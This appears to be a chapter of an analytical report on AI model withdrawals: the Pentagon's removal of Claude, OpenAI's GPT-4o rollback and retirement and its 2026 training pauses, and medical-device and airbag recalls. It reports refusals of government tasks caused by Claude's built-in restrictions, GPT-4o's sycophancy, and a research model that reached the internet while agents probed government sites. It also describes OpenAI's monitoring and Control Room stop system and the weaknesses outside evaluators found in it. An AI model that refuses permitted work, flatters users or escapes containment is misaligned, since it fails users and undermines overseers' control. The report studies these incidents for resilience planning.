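Customers also didn't know how long the suspension would last. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible, but the letter applied "until further notice". On June 27, Axios reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5's return. A firm that spent two weeks moving its work to another provider would have finished just before Fable 5 came back, but a firm that chose to wait risked being without it for months.

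A second American provider would have been an incomplete safeguard. Two providers with separate data centers are unlikely to suffer the same technical fault, but the same government can restrict the best models of both. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. GPT-5.6 was new, so nobody lost a model they were already using, but an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government.

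## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Fable 5's customers lost a model they had used for three days, whereas the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had used Claude since 2024 and relied on it in military operations. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to stop using Claude. The department planned to remove it in about six months and took just over seven. Court papers and press reports from those months are probably the fullest public account of an organization removing an AI assistant it depended on.

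### The dispute and the order

In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

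Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The department held that the law and the military should determine how it uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also said that Anthropic expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception.

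Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the contract could have ended there. Instead, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. When the company refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic labeled a supply-chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He added that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

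| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the supply-chain-risk label |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives his letter |
| March 5 | The department announces the designation and gives its offices 180 days to remove Claude |
| March 26 | A California court blocks the orders and one of two designations |
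| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 1 | The 180 days end |
| September 10 | Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| September 25 | The Washington court upholds the designation before it |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Claude |

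News reports date the designation anywhere from February 27 to March 5 because they count from different steps. The best date is March 3, when Hegseth made the formal determination. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US* that the public announcement came on March 5. Anthropic did not see the determination itself until March 19, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

The deadline is less clear. The department's chief information officer set the 180-day limit in a March 5 memo, so it ends on September 1. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors the same date, but in July TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) described that date as earlier than the Pentagon's deadline, so the department may have extended the general deadline by then.

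### A model that Anthropic could not switch off

The department used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, a software company whose Maven system helps the military analyze intelligence and choose targets. The California district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once a partner had installed it, or see what users asked it.

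This arrangement was closer to running a downloaded model than to renting one. In June, Anthropic could remove Fable 5 for every customer within hours of a government order, but the Pentagon had to remove Claude from its systems itself. Military operations could therefore continue during the phase-out, but Claude would not shut off automatically on the last day, and staff could keep using it in each system until someone removed it.

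The department needed that time. Trump gave his order on the eve of the war with Iran (Fortune, 2026), and the military used Claude in the fighting. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

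### What had to be replaced

In late 2024, Claude became the first advanced model to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified networks. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, it was the only large language model publicly known to be running on them until early 2026. The magazine's reporting and a Reuters story in Air Force Times together describe five things that had to change.

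| What had to change | What people expected | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Installing another is simple | Anonymous source close to Palantir |
| Prompts and workflows in Maven | Palantir must rebuild parts of its software | Anonymous source |
| Agents that staff had built | Developers would lose them | Reuters, without naming a source |
| Security certification | 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an old one | Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security |
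| Users' habits | More missed errors at first | Lauren Kahn, Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official |

As in the imaginary claims office, the main obstacle was the prompts written for the old model. Maven had many such prompts, along with workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had built using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir had a strong financial reason to hurry, since its Maven-related contracts with the department and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. Reuters could not establish how long the rebuilding would take (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026).

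Kahn, describing classified networks, said that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent working on its own, and that Claude had no connection to weapons. This seems to conflict with the report that developers would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, but the developers may have been working outside those networks. An agent that only searches data is also very different from one that acts without supervision.

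The department moved about 90% of the work in a little over six months, less time than Saunders had estimated for certification. One likely reason is that a new model inside an approved platform needs less checking than a whole new system. For each new version of Claude, the department and the cloud companies had run security tests, given the model prompts that imitated real work, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. They could reuse much of that procedure for a rival's model. The department also hurried, and nobody outside it knows whether it shortened any tests.

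Users' habits are easy to overlook because software inventories don't list them. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Suppose that two models each make 10 errors in 1,000 claims at the imaginary insurer. Staff catch 8 of the old model's errors because they know where to look, but only 4 of the new one's. The errors that reach customers triple, from 2 to 6, although the new model is just as accurate. Staff who had built more of their work around Claude would have more to relearn.

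### Excel, delay and a bet on a settlement

One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to doing some searches of large data sets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Another said developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code but should not have relied on a single tool. An IT contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

A Pentagon technologist said that some other staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. This delay adds to the work, since someone will eventually have to rebuild each new workflow for another model.

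The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly for a different reason, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Waiting can make sense. Suppose an orderly move takes 100 days of staff time and a late, rushed one takes 150. If p is the chance of a settlement that makes the move unnecessary, waiting requires an average of 150 × (1 − p) staff days, which is less than 100 whenever p is above one-third.

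In early March, anyone who knew how the talks were going could plausibly have put the chance of a settlement at one in three. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". But deciding whether to wait based on those odds ignores the harm of missing the deadline with the work unfinished, which could fall on people who had no part in the decision. The two sides had not reached a settlement by the time the Pentagon finished moving off Claude.

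Reuters did not name any of the people who gave these accounts, in many cases because they had no permission to speak publicly. The accounts agree with one another, and Saunders said on the record that the change meant lost productivity. Still, staff who resent an order have more reason to call a reporter than staff who are carrying it out. One of the same officials said that people were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over the issue. There is no count of how many people delayed or how much working time the manual searches took.

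Contractors also did not know how far the ban reached. The investor Alexander Harstrick told CNBC that ten defense companies in his firm's portfolio had backed away from Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Government lawyers later told the California court that the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. Some companies had probably paid to replace a tool they were allowed to keep. Contractors that want the Pentagon's business will often read an unclear order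 cautiously anyway, so they may drop a model from more places than the law requires.

### Civilian agencies that stopped at once

Trump's order gave most civilian agencies no phase-out. On the same day, a Friday, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Claude. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until further notice.

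The court papers show how fast agencies can cut off access to Claude, but very little about what happened to the work that used it. On March 2, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to find out what depended on Claude and to look for alternatives. An organization planning a withdrawal would do both before setting a date. The clearest sign of interrupted work is that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

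Civilian agencies could probably stop faster than the Pentagon because most had built less around Claude. If staff use a chatbot in a browser, an administrator can block it in an afternoon, and the staff can write their own memos. This difference fits the layers of dependence described earlier, but it has not been measured, since no agency has published how much it used Claude or what it lost. The March 26 injunction also blocked the orders after less than four weeks, so any important loss may have been brief.

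The government acted inconsistently. NASA ended at least some access to Claude around the time of the order. By April, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos, according to news reports cited by the California district court. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then removing Anthropic's other products.

### New suppliers

OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the February 27 orders. The department also reached agreements with Google and with xAI, Grok's developer. All three companies accepted the principle of "all lawful purposes", according to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. OpenAI added limits on surveillance after protests from its employees and the public. It says its contract prohibits mass domestic surveillance and prohibits its models from directing weapons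 independently where law or policy requires human control. Critics consider this weaker than what Anthropic wanted, because the limit on weapons applies only where existing rules already require human control.

Signing the contracts took much less time than preparing the models for use. In February, an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies "are just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The official was anonymous, but the admission is more believable because it weakened the department's negotiating position. In June, three months into the phase-out, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported.

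According to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026), the department was meanwhile expanding Maven and reportedly decided in March to make it a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt. Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software while preparing it for more users.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This was the first public figure for progress, but he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If the department had moved at an even pace in the 189 days since the memo that ordered the removal, the last tenth would take another 21 days, until October 1.

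### When Claude left Maven

On October 5, the BBC reported that the department had completely stopped using Claude (Ferreira, 2026, *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic*). The department had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems, according to another account of the BBC's report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). A former defense official told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful.

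Michael said on September 10 that all of the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". But according to 吳, several unnamed people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. They said it was used to sort satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible targets, which is very close to what Maven does.

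Both accounts could be true if the remaining work was in other classified systems similar to Maven. Palantir may also have installed the new models in Maven months earlier while some users still had access to Claude. An official might call that work "transitioned" even if some people still used Claude every day. Michael spoke under his own name and was in a position to know, but he had an interest in making the move look easy. The BBC's sources had less reason to protect the department, but readers can't judge how close they were to Maven. On this evidence, Claude was probably still used for some targeting or intelligence work in late September, but it is uncertain whether Maven still used it.

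Other organizations can avoid this ambiguity by counting requests to the old model rather than installations of the new one. A system has moved when it sends no requests to the old model over a normal working period that includes month-end jobs and other rare tasks.

### How well the replacements worked

Michael said that the move had "been great". He said people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Greater speed would not fix the inconsistent answers the IT contractor had complained about, although the models had also changed in the six months between that complaint and Michael's remarks. The department has not published any test comparing the old and new models on the same military tasks.

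Officials who used the replacements on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, anonymously gave Vincent mixed reports. One used AI for everything possible and refused to look at any work that staff had not run through it. Another pays for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems.

That twelvefold difference does not measure what the department lost by removing Claude, because GenAI.mil apparently never had Claude. The talks about adding it were the ones that broke down. The official complained mostly about the platform, which could not connect to an inbox or let the official build agents. A better model in the same restricted chat window would have closed only part of the gap. The remark does suggest the same temptation to work around a restriction as in Italy in 2023, although the official did not say that the work done at home was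 government work.

Michael also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, regardless of who was right in the dispute. He argued that the leading model changes every month, so a department tied to one company could end up with an inferior tool. The removal is an even better reason to have more than one, because the department could have moved some work within days if a second company's model had already been approved for classified networks by February.

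A second contract alone would not have been enough. Palantir would still have had to rewrite prompts built for Claude unless it had been testing them on both models all along, which would have cost money every month, even while Claude was available. The department may not have had much choice at first. Claude was the first model to pass its checks, and the official said in February that the others had not caught up. Starting with one model was probably a smaller mistake than letting Maven and other systems grow dependent on it for more than a year without an approved substitute.

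### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The California district court considered the first designation, along with the February 27 orders. On August 27 it ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

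In April, three judges of the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation, made under a 2018 law, while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed possible financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

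Deutscher (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban*, explains that the courts differed partly because the laws differ. They also saw the danger differently, which matters to anyone who depends on a supplier's model. The Washington majority feared that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

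If a model's training leads it to refuse a request, the user loses the service for that task even though no one has switched the model off. The California court had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. For the Pentagon's version, the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was a term of the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it.

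The department's argument also changed during the case. On March 17, Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Testing before deployment is the obvious defense, though tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare conditions. The government said it did not trust Anthropic, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department therefore has to test its new suppliers' models just as carefully.

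After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review the decision. A third court, in San Francisco, had put the government's appeal against the March injunction on hold until the Washington judges ruled. None of these cases was likely to bring Claude back to the Pentagon. Even the March injunction left the department free to choose other suppliers, so an office that delayed its move in the hope of a court victory might still have had to replace Claude if Anthropic won.

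## OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o and its 2026 pauses

The US government ordered the removal of Fable 5 and of the Pentagon's Claude. More often, developers choose to withdraw a model because they have found a fault or no longer want to maintain an old version. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, which it added to ChatGPT in May 2024, for each of these reasons. In 2026 it also twice paused work on its newest models, although its researchers rely heavily on AI.

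### An update reversed within days

OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o after its release, and an update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. Its answers flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it edited ChatGPT's standing instructions (its system prompt), which reduced the flattery without changing the model. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

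The rollback was easy because OpenAI still had the version that people had been using a few days earlier. Users' prompts and habits already suited that version, and hardly anyone could have built a procedure around the new one in a weekend. OpenAI also ran the model on computers it controlled, so one change reached everyone without users having to do anything. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The same fault would have been harder to undo after six months, because customers would have adjusted their work to the new version.

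OpenAI found the update's sycophancy harder to detect than to remove. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It later suspected a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The user trial had a similar weakness, since it also relied partly on whether people liked the answers.

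OpenAI did not announce the changes in advance because it expected them to be subtle. An office whose draft letters became more flattering that weekend could not easily have told whether the model or one of its own prompts was responsible. OpenAI has since promised to announce such updates and their known limitations, and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

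In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This moved users to an unfamiliar model, unlike the April change, which had returned them to one they knew. Users protested, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

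On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other old models from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). It said that retiring them would let it concentrate on the models most people use, and acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating. According to company figures in eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

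0.1% of 500 million people is still half a million. That share understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 2% of paying users were still choosing it each day.

Many of these people were attached to GPT-4o, which is different from depending on it. A subscriber who enjoys the model's warm style loses something when OpenAI withdraws it, even if the new model does every task better. A claims office may be unable to process claims without its model, even if the staff feel no attachment to it.

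OpenAI explained that it restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred the model's conversational style. More time helps with the work but does little for people who prefer the old model. When the retirement came in February 2026, individual users protested again under the hashtag #keep4o, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* mentions, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

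### The notice that businesses got

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs until April 3, longer than other users. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up with its own instructions and files. The table compares the April 3 deadline with the general one and with two later retirements listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

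| Model retired from ChatGPT in 2026 | Announced | Removed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general use | January 29 | February 13 | 15 |
| GPT-4o in business customers' custom GPTs | January 29 | April 3 | 64 |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28 | June 27 | 30 |
| o3 | May 28 | August 26 | 90 |

The extra time could let a firm finish its tests. Suppose the imaginary claims office had 30 custom GPTs and one employee needed two working days to retest each on a new model. That employee would have finished five before February 13 and 22 before April 3. Two employees could have finished ten before February 13 and all 30 before April 3.

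Firms whose own software used GPT-4o through the API kept their access in February, and OpenAI promised advance notice before ending it. These programs were the most likely to rely on GPT-4o, so the episode provides little evidence of how firms cope with losing a model they depend on.

According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, enterprise and education customers can also turn on certain older models for a limited time if their procedures rely on them, but this helps only customers who know which of their procedures do.

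### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its research, both because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because of evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be capable of severe cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter requirements.

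On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A pause in September came after a research model gained limited internet access.

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two weeks; announced August 18 | September 20 to October 1; announced September 25 |
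| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and running them with tools |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | ChatGPT and the public API |
| What did not restart with the rest | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The training run of the model involved, which OpenAI planned to replace with a new one |

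OpenAI brought its research back in stages that summer. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its advanced models in research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume, some only after changes. On August 18, OpenAI still had to move many jobs involving Astra to more secure systems, and it was moving safety research first.

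An ordinary firm could recover from a withdrawal in a similar way, by restarting the work it needs most first. But OpenAI had an advantage over Fable 5's customers because it knew why the work had stopped and could set the conditions for restarting it.

OpenAI set those conditions itself. In September it said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Three weeks after the restart, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Their finding is a reason to have outsiders test such a system before work resumes, although it doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, since the vulnerabilities may have been minor.

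OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would be stricter than the usual practice, in which a run continues unless someone finds a reason to pause it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the arrangements since then. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. As a result, staff may wait longer for a new model, but they are probably less likely to lose it suddenly.

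### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI built a central system named Control Room to stop research work quickly. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research job that runs a model, including agents working in training and evaluation. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It does not cover the services that customers use.

Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take much longer than 35 seconds. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the job if they can't. An hour could pass between the system detecting the activity and anyone ordering a pause.

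OpenAI has automated the decision to stop a training job in at least one case, when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This keeps models from running unsupervised, but it turns a fault in the safety system into an outage. If Control Room were down for 0.1% of the year, researchers would lose almost nine hours of model use. A research company can probably tolerate that. The claims office might accept the same rule for an agent that pays claims, but not for the only system that records new ones.

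### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not published the cost of either pause. In August it said only that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The September pause covered eight working days, so if it had stopped every AI tool, that researcher would have gone without $19,200 of AI use.

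This is almost certainly too high. Emberson calculates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. If the $2,400 figure is for October, use in September was closer to $1,200 a day, or $9,600 over the pause. The suspension also did not cover every tool.

List prices don't measure the loss well, because OpenAI runs the models on computing capacity it already pays for, and an idle agent frees some of that capacity for other work. The loss is the research that people would have finished with the agents, minus what they finished without them. OpenAI has published no estimate of it.

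Delays to training may have cost the company more. A run that stops for 11 days finishes about 11 days late, even if other jobs use the chips in the meantime. OpenAI also lost whatever computing had gone into the run it abandoned in September.

The permanent safeguards could eventually use more computing than the pauses left idle. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. At that rate, 125 days of monitoring would use as much computing as the monitored work itself uses in 25 days, the combined length of the two pauses. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost on to customers. The company didn't say how much of its total computing it monitors.

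### Whether staff kept their assistants

The September pause would have severely tested OpenAI's resilience if its researchers had lost all of their agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which OpenAI published two weeks before the pause, describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once.

OpenAI's staff probably lost access only to the most capable models. The suspension covered running those models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and a coding agent can't work without tools. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, adds that the company resumed internal use of its frontier models on October 1, so some staff use had evidently stopped too. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the pause did not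 affect ChatGPT or the public API, and none of these accounts mentions OpenAI barring staff from released models. A researcher who lost an unreleased model could most likely have used one of those instead.

The growth in agent use fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If use was doubling every month, stopping every agent for the last 11 days of September would still have left that month's total about 10% higher than August's. Daily figures for the pause would settle the question, especially if they separated released models from unreleased ones.

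OpenAI had withdrawn a model from its own staff before. In July 2026, it reported that it had paused internal deployment of a new model for long-running tasks because of safety incidents, then rebuilt the safeguards around it. This was closer to losing an everyday work tool than a pause in training is. But because the model was new, the staff, like Fable 5's customers, had little time to become dependent on it.

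## Recalls of products that users could not replace

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back in 2025 because no safety fault had forced it to remove the model. Bringing back a dangerous product would put users at risk again. Makers of medical devices and cars have had to recall dangerous products that people needed every day, and two of those recalls show what happens when safe replacements run short.

### Fifteen million breathing machines

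People with sleep apnea, whose airway closes repeatedly during sleep, often use a CPAP or BiPAP machine, which pushes air through a mask to hold the airway open. Ventilators provide more breathing support, and some patients cannot survive without one. The Dutch company Philips put the same type of polyurethane foam into about 20 models of these machines to make them quieter. The foam could break down, causing users to inhale or swallow black particles or breathe in chemicals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists possible effects from headaches to cancer in its *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*.

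Philips (2021) announced the recall on June 14, 2021. The company had received thousands of complaints by then, according to ProPublica. The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide, and the FDA classified the recall as its most serious type.

Philips told CPAP and BiPAP users to stop using their machines and arrange other treatment, though anyone without an alternative could ask a doctor whether continuing was worth the risk. But the FDA's *Certain Philips Respironics Ventilators, BiPAP, and CPAP Machines Recalled* told people using ventilators at home not to stop or change treatment before talking to their health care provider, because they might not have another ventilator available. The machines contained the same foam, but unlike most people with sleep apnea, someone who needs a ventilator to breathe may not survive a night without treatment.

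The FDA's advice on CPAP machines was less absolute than Philips's. It said a doctor might recommend that a patient stop using the machine, borrow a different one, wear a mouthpiece at night or keep using the recalled one. Ventilator users could ask about adding a filter to catch the particles, but the FDA warned that a filter would not stop the chemicals and might restrict airflow. It told CPAP users not to add one.

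In September 2021, Philips expected to finish its repairs and replacements in about 12 months. That month the FDA added the product categories that include CPAP and BiPAP machines to its device shortage list, and it kept them there until July 2023. During those 22 months, patients who followed the advice to stop using their Philips machines could not count on being able to buy one from another company.

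Progress was also hard to measure. Philips claimed on its website 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits", but the FDA found that this number included kits that Philips had sent only to its own repair shops. Considerably fewer working machines had reached American patients.

Nine months into the recall, the FDA ordered Philips to notify all users because its previous efforts had been inadequate. Doctors and patient groups had objected to handing out replacements first come, first served, since going without a machine was far more dangerous for some people than for others. Patients could then submit extra information to be considered for earlier replacement.

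Some repairs introduced new faults. In some repaired ventilators, the replacement foam could come loose and block the air inlet. Some repaired sleep-apnea machines had wrong or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them deliver the wrong prescription or no treatment.

In April 2024, almost three years after the recall began, a federal court ordered Philips, under an agreed plan, to give US patients a repaired machine, a new one or, for some models, a partial refund. Later that month, the company settled US personal injury and medical monitoring claims for $1.1 billion, according to AARC, an association of respiratory therapists. The size of the settlement doesn't show how many people the foam harmed. The FDA's timeline doesn't include the number of patients who went without treatment or kept using a recalled machine, so it can't show whether the advice to stop using the machines prevented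 more harm than it caused.

### New airbags with the old fault

The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate, a chemical that can deteriorate over years of heat and humidity. It may then burn too fast and burst the metal canister, throwing shrapnel at the people in the car. By January 2020 these inflators had killed at least 25 people, and companies were recalling about 100 million of them worldwide, according to WHDH's *Takata recall of 10M inflators could be last of air bag saga*.

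Carmakers couldn't simply replace Takata's airbag inflators with safer ones from another supplier. Takata had made many versions, and each replacement needed brackets and fasteners to hold it properly in a particular airbag, Ridella explained in remarks for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the government later told carmakers to send scarce parts to the riskiest vehicles first.

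In the meantime, some carmakers replaced old Takata inflators with new ones of the same type. By March 2016, they had installed about 4.6 million Takata ammonium-nitrate inflators as replacements, according to a report by minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. At least 2.1 million of these had no drying agent to protect the chemical from moisture, and carmakers would have to replace them again.

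Installing new copies of the same inflator as a temporary repair made sense. NHTSA advised owners to accept them because an old inflator was more likely to explode than a new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inflator is very unlikely to explode in its first six years and that safer parts will arrive in three. The owner could use a new copy until then, but the car would need a second repair.

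Replacing a faulty AI model with a fresh copy does not provide even a temporary period of safety. Model weights do not decay, so if the fault is in them, the copy has it from the first request. Returning to a version from before the fault can work, as it did when OpenAI reversed the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. Moving to another company's model helps only if that model lacks the fault. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could produce the hacking results that Amazon had got from Fable 5, customers who switched to GPT-5.5 in June 2026 avoided the government's order but were still using a model with the same weakness.

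In January 2022 the FDA announced that some Philips Trilogy Evo ventilators, a model outside the original recall, contained the same type of foam as the recalled devices because the factory had used the wrong material. A clinic that chose a Trilogy Evo to avoid the foam might have given patients a ventilator that contained it.

A firm can test for a shared fault before it switches, but it needs a fairly large test. If the claims office's model misjudges one hail claim in 100, an equally bad replacement has a 37% chance of judging 100 randomly chosen hail claims without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 300 claims, that chance falls to about 5%. The office can do better by saving the claims its old model got wrong and testing the replacement on those, since a model with the same fault should misjudge many of them.

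### Waymo's retreat from the freeways

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has repeatedly had to limit what its cars do. Its passengers can usually take another taxi, so they depend on it far less than Philips's patients depended on their machines. Unlike Philips, Waymo could also make a partial withdrawal, which stops only the risky use of a product and leaves the rest running.

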